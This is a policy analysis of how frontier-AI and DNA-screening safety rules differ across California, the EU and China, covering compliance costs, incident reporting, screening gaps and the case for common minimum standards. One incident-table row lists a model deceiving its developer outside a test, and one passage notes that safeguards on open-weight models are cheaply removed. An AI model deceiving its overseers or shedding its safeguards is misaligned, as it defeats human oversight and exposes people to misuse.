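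Suppose a company needs 20 days of staff time to write a safety report for either California or the EU alone, and 12 of those days go on tests and analysis that both reports can use. Writing both takes 28 days, 12 for the shared work and eight more for each report. One common report of the same depth would take 20 days, so divergence accounts for eight of the 28 days. If the common report were shallower, part of any further saving would come from doing less safety work.

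### One model in three markets

A hypothetical developer with revenue above $500 million trains a chatbot model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It keeps the weights private, has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and wants to offer the model to the public in California, the EU and mainland China. Its main duties, apart from incident reports, are as follows.

| | California (SB 53) | European Union | China | What it can reuse |
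|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Tell the Commission within two weeks of crossing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that the model will | None | The computing estimate also shows whether SB 53 applies |
| Safety plan | Publish a framework, review it yearly, publish material changes within 30 days | Set acceptable risk levels in writing before release | No binding duty | Most of the text, in California and the EU |
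| Tests | Assess catastrophic risks | Test for four named risks, normally with independent evaluators | Check answers and refusals for prohibited content | Weapons, cyber and loss-of-control tests, in California and the EU |
| Filing before launch | None | Report to the AI Office justifying the release | Security assessment filed with the internet regulator | Basic facts about the model |
| Disclosure at launch | Public transparency report | Public summary of training content, copyright policy, information for business customers | Algorithm filing within ten working days | Basic facts about the model |
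| Labels on output | None in SB 53 | Machine-readable mark | Visible or audible notice, plus data in the file naming the provider | Possibly one file mark, if it meets both specifications |
| After launch | Summary of internal-use risks, normally every three months | Keep documentation ready for the AI Office | Explain training data and algorithms to inspectors | Parts of the technical record |

Much of the expensive technical work required by California and the EU is the same. A developer could write one framework that meets the Code's stricter demands and publish it in California too. Its lawyers might object, because California could then also seek a penalty if the developer broke a commitment it had made to the EU. Some companies may therefore keep two documents even though one could satisfy both sets of rules.

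Little of this helps in China, where the compulsory tests mainly concern content. The developer will probably build a separate Chinese version with its own filters, since a single worldwide version would have to refuse political questions that Californians and Europeans may lawfully ask. Divergent rules cause this extra expense, but agreement on frontier safety would not remove it, because the Chinese content rules serve a different purpose.

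A company can obey all the duties in the table at once. A conflict is most likely to come from export law. Chinese inspectors can ask a provider for technical help, and an American developer might need a US licence before giving them controlled technology. If the US government refused the licence, the company might have to choose between breaking American law and giving up the Chinese service.

Incident reports are harder to combine, because each jurisdiction counts different events.

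| Event | California | EU, for a signatory of the Code | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | No report | 5 days | As cybersecurity rules require |
| Loss of control that causes a death | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 10 days | No deadline specific to AI |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, if the harm is on a catastrophic scale | 2 days | As cybersecurity rules require |
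| Model deceives its developer outside a test, raising catastrophic risk, with no harm yet | 15 days | No report | No duty specific to AI |
| Model produces illegal content | No report | Only if serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights follows | Stop it, correct the model and report |

A company that meets the shortest deadline meets the others, and it can investigate once and use the findings everywhere. The extra work is judging each event against several definitions, often within days, and sending separate reports to Sacramento, Brussels and Beijing. SB 53 has no provision for a report to the AI Office to replace the one it requires.

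The example suggests that the extra paperwork of complying with both California's and the EU's rules costs little compared with training and testing a frontier model. Developers do not publish what they spend on each legal duty, so the example cannot include a figure for the extra paperwork.

### AI products withheld from Europe

Delays can cost a company more than paperwork does, and Apple's is the best-documented recent case. On 8 June 2026, Apple announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant, and said it would not be available on iPhones or iPads in the EU when the new operating systems came out later that year. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) attributes the delay to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that makes the largest technology companies open their platforms to rivals. European users could still use Siri AI on Mac computers and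 the Vision Pro headset.

Apple argued that the Commission's reading of the DMA would force it to let any rival assistant read messages, make purchases and control other apps without adequate protection. It proposed an intermediary program that would let rivals use the same features safely, and wanted to launch Siri AI at once and introduce the program over 18 months. The Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that nothing in the DMA stopped Apple from launching products and that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to The Straits Times' *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in the EU*. The Commission says Apple sought an exemption and did not develop a way for users to choose other AI agents.

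Both sides have an interest in their own account of the delay. The delay is real either way, but it is weak evidence about AI safety law because the AI Act did not cause it. Apple would still have had the same dispute if California and the EU had identical rules for frontier models. The company also held Siri AI back in China while it worked through local requirements, so the same product faced different launch conditions in three markets.

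It was the second such delay, after Apple withheld its original AI features from European iPhones at launch, as The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* recounts. Apple says EU law has also delayed live translation on AirPods and control of an iPhone from a Mac, according to PhoneArena's *The Siri AI debacle on your iPhone is Apple's fault*. None of these accounts estimates what users or Apple lost.

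A US restriction on foreign users caused the clearest recent interruption to a frontier model. Anthropic shut off Claude Fable 5 worldwide for 18 days in June because it could not tell foreign users from Americans. A rule that treats users differently by nationality can therefore disrupt service even for customers it was not meant to restrict.

Some of the complexity that companies complain about comes from rules within a single jurisdiction. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) maps the AI Act alongside eight other sets of EU rules, including those on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. An agent that answers customers' questions mainly has to meet transparency and data protection rules, but one that ranks job applicants also falls into the AI Act's high-risk class. According to the paper, the AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents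 by early 2026. The paper proposes 12 steps for working out which rules apply, and a European start-up would still need to go through all of them if the EU signed a treaty with the United States or China.

### What a DNA screening mandate would cost

More figures are available for biotechnology. In May 2026, five months after the Biotech Act was proposed, European Commission staff published the analysis behind it. Several companies had told them that diverging national rules on screening synthetic DNA were hard to comply with. The staff did not estimate the cost of that difficulty in their figures for screening, which give the estimated yearly cost of a common EU mandate compared with current practice.

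| Annual cost of an EU screening mandate | € million |
|---|---|
| Enforcement by the EU and member states | 15.3 |
| Suppliers | 10.5–22.2 |
| Customers' paperwork | 16.4 |
| **Direct total** | **42.2–53.9** |
| Research delayed, abandoned or made dearer | 97 |
| Lower productivity at suppliers | 12.3–24.8 |
| **Highest total** | **about 176** |

The lower figure for suppliers is based on the assumption that 30 per cent of the roughly 100 custom DNA companies in the EU already check their customers, and that each of the others hires one person and buys or adapts software. The higher figure comes from a per-order cost model adapted from RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026). Donations, including one from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, helped pay for RAND's study.

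RAND's estimate is much higher, at €420 million in 2027 and an average of €660 million a year over ten years. In 90 per cent of its 1,000 simulations, which had more than 200 uncertain inputs, the average fell between €150 million and €1.71 billion. RAND expects costs to private parties of about 20 per cent of the market's value, whereas the Commission's estimate of direct costs to suppliers and customers comes to 5 to 8 per cent of the market it considers. This is partly because RAND modelled the whole market for synthetic DNA and RNA longer than 50 letters, while the Commission covered only custom-made sequences. RAND also calls its cost assumptions conservative.

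Both studies conclude that screening is worth the money, because even a small cut in the chance of a pandemic has a very high expected value. RAND's summary gives an average net benefit of €4.6 billion a year, but in its detailed results €4.6 billion is the figure for 2036 and the ten-year average is €3.5 billion. About 7 per cent of its simulations showed a net loss.

These costs come from having a rule at all. A common EU mandate would save money for suppliers that now deal with several national systems, but it would increase total spending on compliance because most suppliers would have to start checking customers. Nobody seems to have measured the saving. RAND estimates that wider adoption of screening abroad would raise the EU's net benefit by about half, but the benefits in its model are avoided biological harm, not lower compliance costs.

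### How suppliers that skip screening undercut the rest

Most of the suppliers RAND interviewed favoured mandatory screening, saying they could not compete with firms that skip screening or ignore its results. Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, makes the same complaint but gives no cost per order.

RAND's assumptions allow a rough calculation. It assumes that a supplier spends €100 checking the customer behind each flagged order, and its experts expected screening to flag between 0.5 and 4 per cent of orders. Spread over every order, the check costs:

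0.005 × €100 = €0.50, up to 0.04 × €100 = €4

RAND notes that some companies put the cost of a customer check at $20, which would cut the average to between $0.10 and $0.80. Research cited by the European Commission gives a lower figure of about €1 per customer, falling to €0.20 as AI does more of the verification. These figures leave out some costs, such as staff training. Free screening software exists, but suppliers told RAND that most of the expense comes afterwards, from training, labour and customer checks.

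An extra €4 for checking would add 1% to the price of a €400 order but 10% to a €40 one. The Commission's staff say that synthetic DNA and RNA have become more than 100 times cheaper in 20 years, so a fixed checking cost will take a growing share of the price unless it falls too. Delays may matter more than money, because a virologist with a legitimate project may have to wait while a careful supplier reviews a flagged gene that a careless one could start making at once.

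Tight budgets push researchers towards the cheapest supplier of synthetic nucleic acids, whether or not it meets recognised screening standards, according to *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight* (2025), a perspective article by American biosafety practitioners. Many researchers order with institutional credit cards, which typically bypass advance approval.

The evidence of harm to careful suppliers is still mostly testimony. Some of the companies RAND interviewed had noticed no loss of customers, and a small European supplier that screens every order told a Commission workshop that the checks did not slow its business. No study cited here measures how many sales move to suppliers that skip screening. Buyers may also struggle to tell which suppliers screen. A directory that RAND cites lists about 1,000 suppliers in 81 countries. Of these suppliers, 69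 are known to screen and 16 are known not to. The practices of the rest are largely unknown, although members of the industry's screening consortium account for more than half of the world's capacity.

### Multinational clinical trials as an analogy

Drug trials have a longer record of the same problem. A company that wants to test a medicine in several EU countries submits one application in two parts. One member state leads the scientific assessment, with comments from the others, and each country then separately assesses matters such as consent forms and the suitability of its hospitals. The EU has had a common regulation on trials since 2014, yet the European Commission finds that authorisation is still slow, particularly for multinational trials. The proposed Biotech Act would cut the maximum time for a first application from 106 days to 75, or from 75 to 47 if officials need no further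 information.

The EU requires an environmental risk assessment for gene therapies that contain genetically modified organisms, and member states apply the underlying law differently. The US drug regulator exempts the vast majority of gene therapies from such an assessment at the trial stage. The European Commission proposes an exemption for low-risk therapies, and expects this and a related change in definitions to save 0.15 to 0.3 person-years per application, or roughly two to four months of one person's work. This forecast is one of the few available figures for the effect of a particular difference between jurisdictions.

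Legal definitions can delay a product longer than paperwork does. One engineered blood vessel for repairing severe arterial injuries contains no living cells, so it did not fit the EU's definition of a tissue-engineered product. The European Commission says its classification remained uncertain for 18 years, while the United States approved it. An AI model or a strand of DNA that fits one jurisdiction's categories but not another's could face similar delays.

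The share of the world's trials held in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) fell from 18 per cent in 2013 to 9 per cent in 2023, while China's rose from under 10 per cent to nearly 30 per cent. The number of applications in the EU stayed broadly stable over that period, so Europe's share fell mostly because trials increased elsewhere. The Commission lists regulatory complexity as only one of several causes.

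Its estimates of savings from the reform are equally uncertain. One survey-based study gives €1.24 billion a year, but some questions drew fewer than ten answers. Another gives direct savings of €1.5 billion to €3.1 billion, assuming that better administration would cut the cost of a trial by 5 per cent. Both combine the gain from aligning national procedures with the gain from simplifying them, so neither shows what divergence alone costs.

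### Universities with foreign partners

A university has fewer people than a drug company to deal with several regulators. American university biosafety offices commonly have fewer than three full-time professional staff, according to *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*. The same people may handle reviews of risky research, chemical safety, animal research, training and emergencies. The paper reports that overlapping rules lead some institutions to flag harmless material for fear of liability, and that some researchers avoid certain subjects. It was written by practitioners who have to run these systems, and it describes overlap between American rules.

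Research with a foreign partner can require approvals from both countries. A project in Germany with US federal funding may need an American check on the German institution as well as the German authority's consent to high-risk genetic work. If the project also needs the new US federal review, each country's review might take 90 days. The partners would wait about three months if the two reviews ran at the same time, and about six if one authority waited for the other's decision. Both reviews are required even where they examine the same containment plan.

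For researchers with a Chinese partner, losing the project may be a bigger problem than paperwork. If the US government listed China as a country of concern, sharing paperwork would not restore federal funding. There seems to be no reliable estimate of how many international projects universities delay, redesign or abandon because of differing rules.

### Who gains from complexity

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, which favours large firms. The European Commission's lower estimate of the cost to DNA suppliers works out at about €150,000 a year for each company that does not yet check its customers. That would be 15 per cent of sales for a firm that sells €1 million of DNA a year, and 0.3 per cent for one that sells €50 million. The Commission also found that small biotechnology firms often lack regulatory staff and pay outside consultants instead. Every extra set of rules adds to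 those fees, so consultants can also benefit from divergence.

Large suppliers have mostly borne the cost already. RAND cites an estimate that five companies, all members of the industry consortium, hold 45 to 50 per cent of the world market for gene synthesis. Some suppliers RAND interviewed acknowledged that a mandate could at first burden smaller companies, which might need help.

Frontier AI fits this pattern less well, because the revenue and computing thresholds exempt many small developers. The most exposed firms are probably new developers that can raise enough money to cross the EU threshold but have no legal department. A company such as Google can assign separate teams to EU and California rules, while a start-up with one lawyer may have to launch in one market at a time.

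## Do gaps between the rules weaken safety?

The argument that protection depends on the weakest jurisdiction is partly right about DNA and open-weight AI, but it applies poorly to laboratory accidents. A customer refused by every DNA supplier in one country can try a supplier in another. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, argues that a single underregulated DNA supplier can become a loophole that defeats screening for everyone. If so, stricter rules in the United States or the European Union achieve little until the most permissive country adopts them too.

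### Sums and weakest links

A public good is something that benefits everyone, including people who did not pay for it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount available is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some goods follow other rules. If each person looks after one link of a chain, the smallest contribution sets the strength of the whole. For three contributors, the two rules are:

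sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + x₃

weakest link: X = the smallest of x₁, x₂ and x₃

Suppose jurisdictions A, B and C have protection levels of 7, 6 and 2 out of 10. The numbers are invented.

| | A | B | C | Sum | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 7 | 6 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| C improves by 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 5 |
| A improves by 3 instead | 10 | 6 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| C improves by 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 20 | 6 |

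Under the sum rule, a three-point improvement adds as much protection in A as in C. Under the weakest-link rule, it adds none in A, but in C it more than doubles everyone's protection. Once C overtakes B, B becomes the weakest link and further improvement in C stops helping.

Hirshleifer found that people are less inclined to under-contribute when the weakest-link rule applies, because nobody else's effort can make up for the lowest contributor's shortfall. But this helps only if C cares about the danger. A government that thinks an engineered pandemic very unlikely may stay at 2. Many real cases fall between the two rules, and Cornes (2007) analysed more general formulas that cover them. In such a case, C's low level does more damage than under the sum rule but does not determine the result on its own.

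### Where the DNA suppliers are

Roughly 200 companies worldwide sell gene-length DNA, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio. About 33 per cent are in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the EU. A rule common to all three would therefore not cover nearly a third of these suppliers, about 60 companies. Up to five times as many companies make shorter strands as sell gene-length DNA.

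Sales are distributed differently. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) puts the American share of the market at 55 per cent, although the market report it links to seems to give that figure for North America as a whole.

Companies that screen their orders are often said to hold about 80 per cent of the world's capacity, while the directory that RAND cites lists only 69 of about 1,000 suppliers, or 7 per cent, as known to screen.

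RAND traces the 80 per cent to a 2009 statement by the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the industry's screening group, about its own members. Nobody has verified the figure. EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) attributes it to the consortium and adds that the true proportion of DNA that suppliers screen is unknown. Other writers have been less careful. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* restates 80 per cent of capacity as 80 per cent of "the industry". Hovde and colleagues report an expert estimate that 20 per cent of orders go unscreened, which may be the same figure subtracted from 100.

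The low figure comes from a map of suppliers compiled by IBBIS, an international biosecurity nonprofit. It is a minimum, because the practices of most companies on the map are unknown. The percentage also depends on which companies one counts, so an estimate of 15 per cent could be right for one group of suppliers and wrong for another. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same map but refers to more than 700 known providers, which would make 69 about 10 per cent. If all 69 made gene-length DNA, they would be about a third of IFP's 200.

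Both figures could be roughly true, because a few large companies make most of the DNA. If seven of 100 suppliers had 80 per cent of the capacity and only those seven screened orders, screening would cover 80 per cent of capacity but only 7 per cent of suppliers. The capacity figure better shows how much ordinary trade is screened, but the supplier figure matters more when someone is looking for a company that does not screen.

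### What audits of suppliers found

Some suppliers that screen do it badly. According to IFP, a 2025 study suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, though critics disputed its methods. IFP's writers worked on one unpublished study and reviewed the evidence from two others, and they say these support the general conclusion that some companies that claimed to screen did not do it well enough. RAND also describes a published test in which orders got past several members of the industry consortium, so membership does not guarantee an effective check.

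IFP gives no failure rates, and outsiders cannot check the unpublished studies. The authors also work for an organisation that campaigns for mandatory screening. Even so, the results are a good reason to treat 80 per cent as an upper estimate of the share of capacity that has effective screening.

### Does one careless supplier undo the rest?

An IFP paper rejects the weakest-link argument about DNA screening. It compares screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps American police find stolen cars. Fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one in the cities that adopted it, but car theft there fell sharply because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid. A would-be attacker who cannot tell which suppliers screen similarly risks detection with every order.

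The paper also modelled how risk falls as more suppliers screen. Raising the share that screen from 10 to 20 per cent achieved almost nothing. The benefit grew quickly above 50 to 60 per cent and was substantial at 70 to 80 per cent.

A simple calculation gives an idea of why. Suppose 80 per cent of suppliers screen, their checks catch nine dangerous orders in ten, and the customer cannot tell the suppliers apart. The chance that one order gets through is:

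1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 0.28, or 28 per cent

If only 20 per cent of suppliers screened, the customer's chance of success would be 82 per cent. If a refusal has no consequences and the customer tries three times, the 28 per cent chance rises to about 63 per cent. If the first refusal leads to a police visit, it stays at 28 per cent. Reporting refused orders can therefore matter as much as refusing them.

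The calculation fails if the customer can identify a supplier that does not screen. The weakest-link rule then applies in full, however many other suppliers are careful. This is a problem for rules that work through research grants, such as the new US policy, because grant holders need to know which suppliers are certified, and that information also narrows down which ones might not screen. Requiring every supplier in a country to screen avoids the problem.

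RAND's model of the EU gives a result between the two rules. RAND estimates that an EU-wide mandate would stop about 35 per cent of attacks using synthetic DNA (range 23 to 49 per cent). Most of the rest would succeed through foreign suppliers. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the mandate would stop almost none. A condition on EU research grants would stop about 6 per cent, and voluntary guidance about 1 per cent. These percentages depend on RAND's assumptions about how attackers behave, but they suggest that gaps within a jurisdiction can matter as much as gaps between jurisdictions.

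### Laboratory accidents add up

Accidents are closer to the sum rule. Imagine three countries whose laboratories have a 1, 1 and 4 per cent chance each year of letting a dangerous pathogen escape. The chance of at least one escape is about 5.9 per cent. Halving the risk in the worst country reduces it to about 4 per cent, and halving it in one of the safer countries reduces it to about 5.4 per cent. Safety work in the worst country can help most, but work in the other two still lowers the overall risk even if the worst country does nothing.

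Screening DNA orders would prevent only some of these accidents. RAND assumes that accidents account for about half of the risk in its model, and that about half of these accidents would happen in laboratories approved to handle dangerous pathogens. Suppliers would rightly fill those laboratories' orders, so about a quarter of the modelled risk depends on containment and training, which each country can improve without waiting for the others.

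### Open-weight models

Open-weight AI comes closer to the weakest-link rule, because a model published in one country is available almost everywhere within minutes. But the weak link is the most capable model that anyone can download and misuse, which does not have to come from the country with the weakest law, so a country with no AI law and no leading developer does not make anyone else less safe.

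China matters because its developers publish many of their models. ChinaTalk says leading Chinese models match Western ones on tests of biology knowledge that could be misused, but have much less effective safeguards. Bringing Chinese rules up to the strictest Western standard would help, but probably less than this comparison suggests, because users can cheaply remove the safeguards from American open-weight models too. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* predicts that some developers will publish language models with no safeguards.

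A common rule would also affect only future releases, because nobody can recall the copies that people already have.

### Has anyone moved to escape the rules?

None of the works cited here documents a laboratory, DNA buyer or AI developer that moved to escape a safety rule. RAND assumes regulatory arbitrage in its model. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that arbitrage is rare, because someone who goes abroad to avoid a check has little reason to say so.

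The closest evidence comes from several researchers, who told Hovde and colleagues that American biotechnology firms were sending more of their cheap bulk orders to China. In January 2026, only one Chinese company had declared that it followed the US government's screening framework. But these orders seem to have moved because of price, and some Chinese suppliers screen voluntarily. RAND also heard from suppliers who worried that customers would go elsewhere, but it interviewed only three.

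Screening gives a laboratory little reason to relocate. RAND expects it to make ordering DNA 20 per cent more expensive, but that would raise total research costs by at most 0.2 per cent, because DNA usually makes up less than 1 per cent of a research budget. RAND estimates that orders placed in the EU would fall by 0.6 per cent. The mandate would cost more than it saved only if over 11 per cent of research stopped or left. Because an order is much easier to move than a laboratory, researchers are more likely to exploit gaps between the rules by buying DNA elsewhere.

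The American ban on funding dangerous gain-of-function research gives scientists a stronger motive to move abroad than a rule they could meet by paying a little more. But a scientist who moved would need a new funder as well as a new laboratory, because the ban also covers federal grants for work overseas.

AI developers gain little by moving their headquarters, because the EU and Chinese rules apply to any company operating in those markets, wherever it is based.

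Strict rules can also raise standards in other countries, although the evidence here is only one case. IFP spoke to a German DNA supplier that had started using a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal grants.

### What is screening worth to one country?

In December 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a cost-benefit analysis of mandatory screening in the UK. According to Hovde and colleagues, it found that every £1 spent would bring £3.50 in security benefits. IFP gives the net benefit as £150 million a year over 20 years. The two figures imply yearly costs of about £60 million and benefits of about £210 million.

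The analysis assumes that screening covers strands longer than 50 base pairs. It estimates the benefits of screening by multiplying the harm from pandemics, toxin releases and other incidents by the reduction in their probability. Nobody can observe that reduction directly. Hovde and colleagues, who favour a mandate, say the result holds under most reasonable assumptions.

RAND adapted the same model to the EU, using European data, and tested how much its result depended on uncertain inputs. It assumed about a 1 per cent chance of a human-caused pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 in 2027. The mandate would still pay for itself unless the true chance was below 0.06 per cent or fewer than 20 per cent of those covered complied. That is a wide margin, but the 1 per cent figure comes from expert forecasts, and such pandemics are too rare to check those forecasts against experience. Because the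 two studies share a model, RAND's favourable result does not independently confirm the British one.

The British study also bears on the weakest-link argument. RAND reports that the UK's net benefit would be six times as large if screening improved worldwide. A country of that size can therefore gain from acting alone, but would gain far more if others acted too. The British government has not endorsed the estimate. In *Genetics*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Vallance (2026) said only that officials had invited RAND to present the analysis and were monitoring the uptake of voluntary guidance.

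### Skill, materials and detection

Someone who finds a supplier that does not screen orders still has to turn the DNA into a working pathogen. Suppose a person has a 30 per cent chance of getting the DNA where suppliers screen and, once they have it, a 5 per cent chance of completing the laboratory work undetected. Their overall chance of success is 1.5 per cent. If weak rules in one country made the DNA certain to arrive, that chance would more than triple, to 5 per cent, but the attempt would still probably fail.

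Some evidence suggests that skill is a barrier. Very few of the novices in the 2026 laboratory trial completed its core tasks, with or without AI. IFP, which helped fund the trial, knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, but it expects better AI to make the work easier. Money is already less of an obstacle, as the DNA for a poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002 and now costs less than $1,000. According to Hovde and colleagues, the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt estimates that about 30,000 people could already assemble a virus capable of causing a pandemic.

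Zakaria and colleagues therefore treat screening as one of several imperfect safeguards that together reduce the risk. Sentinel Bio has moved towards this view. In November 2026, Joshua and colleagues wrote that screening gene-length orders was no longer enough by itself because of advances in AI and genome assembly. They plan to work on securing contract research companies, automated laboratories and stocks of live pathogens, and on ways to pass warnings to the police.

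Multiplying the chances, as in the example above, overstates the protection from several safeguards if the same people can get past all of them. A trained, well-funded team is more likely both to find a careless supplier abroad and to succeed in the laboratory. A gap in one country's rules matters much more for such a team than for a novice working alone.

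## Would common rules be better than competing ones?

A common minimum standard that each jurisdiction may exceed is easier to defend than identical rules. It would close some dangerous gaps while leaving governments free to try stricter or different methods. It would do less to stop large companies from shaping the rules to keep out competitors, or governments from using "safety" law to control speech.

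The case for harmonisation has four premises:

1. The harms cross borders, so each jurisdiction has a stake in the others' rules.
2. Differences between the rules add cost or leave gaps.
3. A common minimum would reduce both.
4. Governments could make that minimum good enough to be worth having.

The first premise is hard to dispute for pathogens and downloadable models, but it does not mean that jurisdictions must wait for one another. RAND finds that screening DNA orders would benefit the EU even if no other country did the same, so the argument for common rules concerns what they would add to the benefits of acting alone. The second premise is more convincing about gaps than about cost, since the extra paperwork for a frontier developer seems inexpensive compared with training a model. Most of the serious objections concern the last two premises.

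### Identical rules or a shared minimum

Suppose the three invented jurisdictions from the earlier weakest-link example, with protection levels of 7, 6 and 2 out of 10, can agree on level 5.

| | A | B | C | Sum | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 7 | 6 | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| Identical rules at 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Minimum of 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 5 |

Identical rules improve the weakest link, but A and B have to give up some of their own protection. Identical rules would achieve nothing against laboratory accidents, where each country's safety work adds to the total. A common minimum improves both the weakest link and the total. However, companies would still have to meet A's and B's stricter rules, so a minimum does much more to close gaps in protection than to cut companies' costs.

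The three might also agree only on level 2, which would change nothing. A weak agreement could even do harm if companies cited it to argue against stricter national laws. Alignment has already lowered one standard in the United States. When New York brought its AI law closer to California's, it cut its maximum penalties, though it kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's.

Zakaria and colleagues recommend raising the global minimum standard for screening in stages, beginning with a basic sequence check, simple identity checks and record-keeping. They argue that if governments require advanced methods from the start, suppliers in countries without rules may not take part at all. Interviews in 15 African countries found that researchers' suppliers did little or no screening, largely because few of those countries had clear rules. This is a good argument for a modest worldwide standard,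 but it is less persuasive for the United States, the EU and China, where the largest suppliers already screen.

A minimum standard can also look demanding on paper and achieve little. *Why implementation gaps could undermine synthetic nucleic acid oversight*, written by biosafety practitioners, reports that small changes in how people interpret "sequence of concern" can greatly change what a screener flags. An international agreement that used the term without defining it would spread the confusion to more countries. The paper still proposes "pragmatic global harmonization", along with pilot schemes, regular revision and risk tiers based on what a sequence does.

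### Learning from different rules

Regulatory competition occurs when governments can choose different rules and companies can choose where to operate. It can push standards down, but it can also show which rules work. *The systemic risk of international financial regulation (Part 2)*, published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, describes good regulation as trial and error, in which states copy what succeeds and discard what fails. If every state has the same rule, nobody can compare it with an alternative.

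This is a serious objection for frontier AI, where nobody yet knows the right rule. California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice, for example, set different deadlines for reporting incidents. After a few years, officials could compare the reports and see whether the shorter deadlines produced useful warnings or hurried guesses. Adopting a single deadline today would prevent that comparison.

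Competing rules work as an experiment only if someone can measure the results. Engineered pandemics are so rare that a country could have a bad screening law for decades without finding out. Officials can instead measure intermediate results, such as how many test orders a screener catches or how long legitimate customers wait. Zakaria and colleagues point out that suppliers and regulators use different definitions and length thresholds, which makes these results hard to compare. Governments would also have to publish what they find, but China's internet regulator does not publish the assessments that AI companies file.

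Some harmonisation would help the three jurisdictions learn more from the differences between their rules. If they agreed on what counts as an incident and how to test a screener, they could compare results while keeping different deadlines and penalties.

*AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) describes the choice as a trade-off between regulatory arbitrage and fragmentation. One way to manage this trade-off is to agree on minimum rules and let governments experiment above that level, where a failed experiment is less likely to endanger other countries.

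### Could everyone make the same mistake?

The best-known warning against common rules comes from bank regulation. The Basel Accords set international standards, including how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, argues that the accords made the 2008 financial crisis worse. They gave banks a reason to hold securities backed by pools of loans such as mortgages, and because the rules were similar worldwide, banks in many countries bought similar assets. Close to half the sponsors of one $1.2 trillion market for financing such assets were institutions outside the United States. When defaults rose among American borrowers with poor credit, lenders could not tell which banks held the bad loans, and short-term lending dried up.

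Romano concludes that global rules should allow "at least a modicum of diversity". But different laws do not guarantee that firms will differ. Goodhart and Wagner (2012) observe in *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* that the biggest banks had come to operate in the same global markets and do similar things. AI developers may likewise use similar methods, with similar flaws, whatever their governments require.

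Having different rules can help when jurisdictions make independent mistakes. If each of three jurisdictions has a 20 per cent chance of writing a rule that fails, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three rules fail is 0.8 per cent.

| | Three separate rules | One common rule |
|---|---|---|
| At least one jurisdiction's rule fails | 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% | 20% |
| All three fail | 0.2³ = 0.8% | 20% |

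Separate rules make it much less likely that regulation fails everywhere at once, but much more likely that it fails in at least one country. In banking, the main danger is a worldwide failure. With a pathogen that spreads between countries, a failure in one country could be enough to cause harm worldwide. Romano's argument therefore applies less well to DNA screening than to finance. The calculation also makes separate rules look better than they are, because governments copy one another, so their mistakes are not really independent.

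Common DNA-screening rules could still spread an error. RAND reports that each member of the industry's screening consortium keeps its own database of flagged sequences, so one company may catch a sequence that another misses. If all switched to a single official list, any omission would affect every supplier. A minimum list that suppliers may add to would preserve some of the current variation between databases.

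A minimum only partly solves the problem. Basel's rules influenced what banks bought, and a required AI safety test could similarly lead every developer to concentrate on passing it. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing on the result developers must achieve and using different tests to check it. Romano notes that securities regulators already coordinate across borders through memoranda of understanding, without identical rules.

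Common rules may also be harder to correct. Even a single government can be slow to update its own guidance. The US health department issued its first guidance on DNA screening in 2010 and began updating it only in 2022, according to Hopkins. Revising an international agreement such as the Basel standards requires many countries to take part. An AI agreement that included a computing threshold or a test method in its main text could be out of date before it took effect.

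### Does uniform DNA screening protect the largest suppliers?

Critics of a screening mandate have reason to suspect regulatory capture because, as NTI notes, major American suppliers have endorsed a law covering the whole US market. Some supporters even argue for the law on commercial grounds. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, companies that meet US security standards would "gain a competitive advantage".

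Hopkins, who supports mandatory screening, accepts that larger companies can comply more easily and so stand to benefit. Requiring suppliers to use outside screening services too soon could also shrink the market, because there might be too few services and no reliable way to test them. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* adds that rising labour costs make screening harder to afford as the price of DNA falls.

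Hovde and colleagues argue that regulatory capture is unlikely. About four companies (IDT, Twist, GenScript and Thermo Fisher) control much of the bulk DNA market, while dozens of smaller ones specialise in products such as very long or complex sequences. New companies struggle to enter the bulk market mainly because large factories produce more cheaply, not because of screening. Specialist DNA is expensive to make, so screening is a small part of its cost. Free screening software is available, and many suppliers already have to screen to sell to federally funded customers.

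Interviews with suppliers and scientists also suggest that a clear standard could save money. Nearly all those interviewed said that the biggest cost of screening came from not knowing how much screening was enough. Suppliers could not tell whether they were spending more than their competitors, and scientists did not know which orders would be flagged or what documents would clear them.

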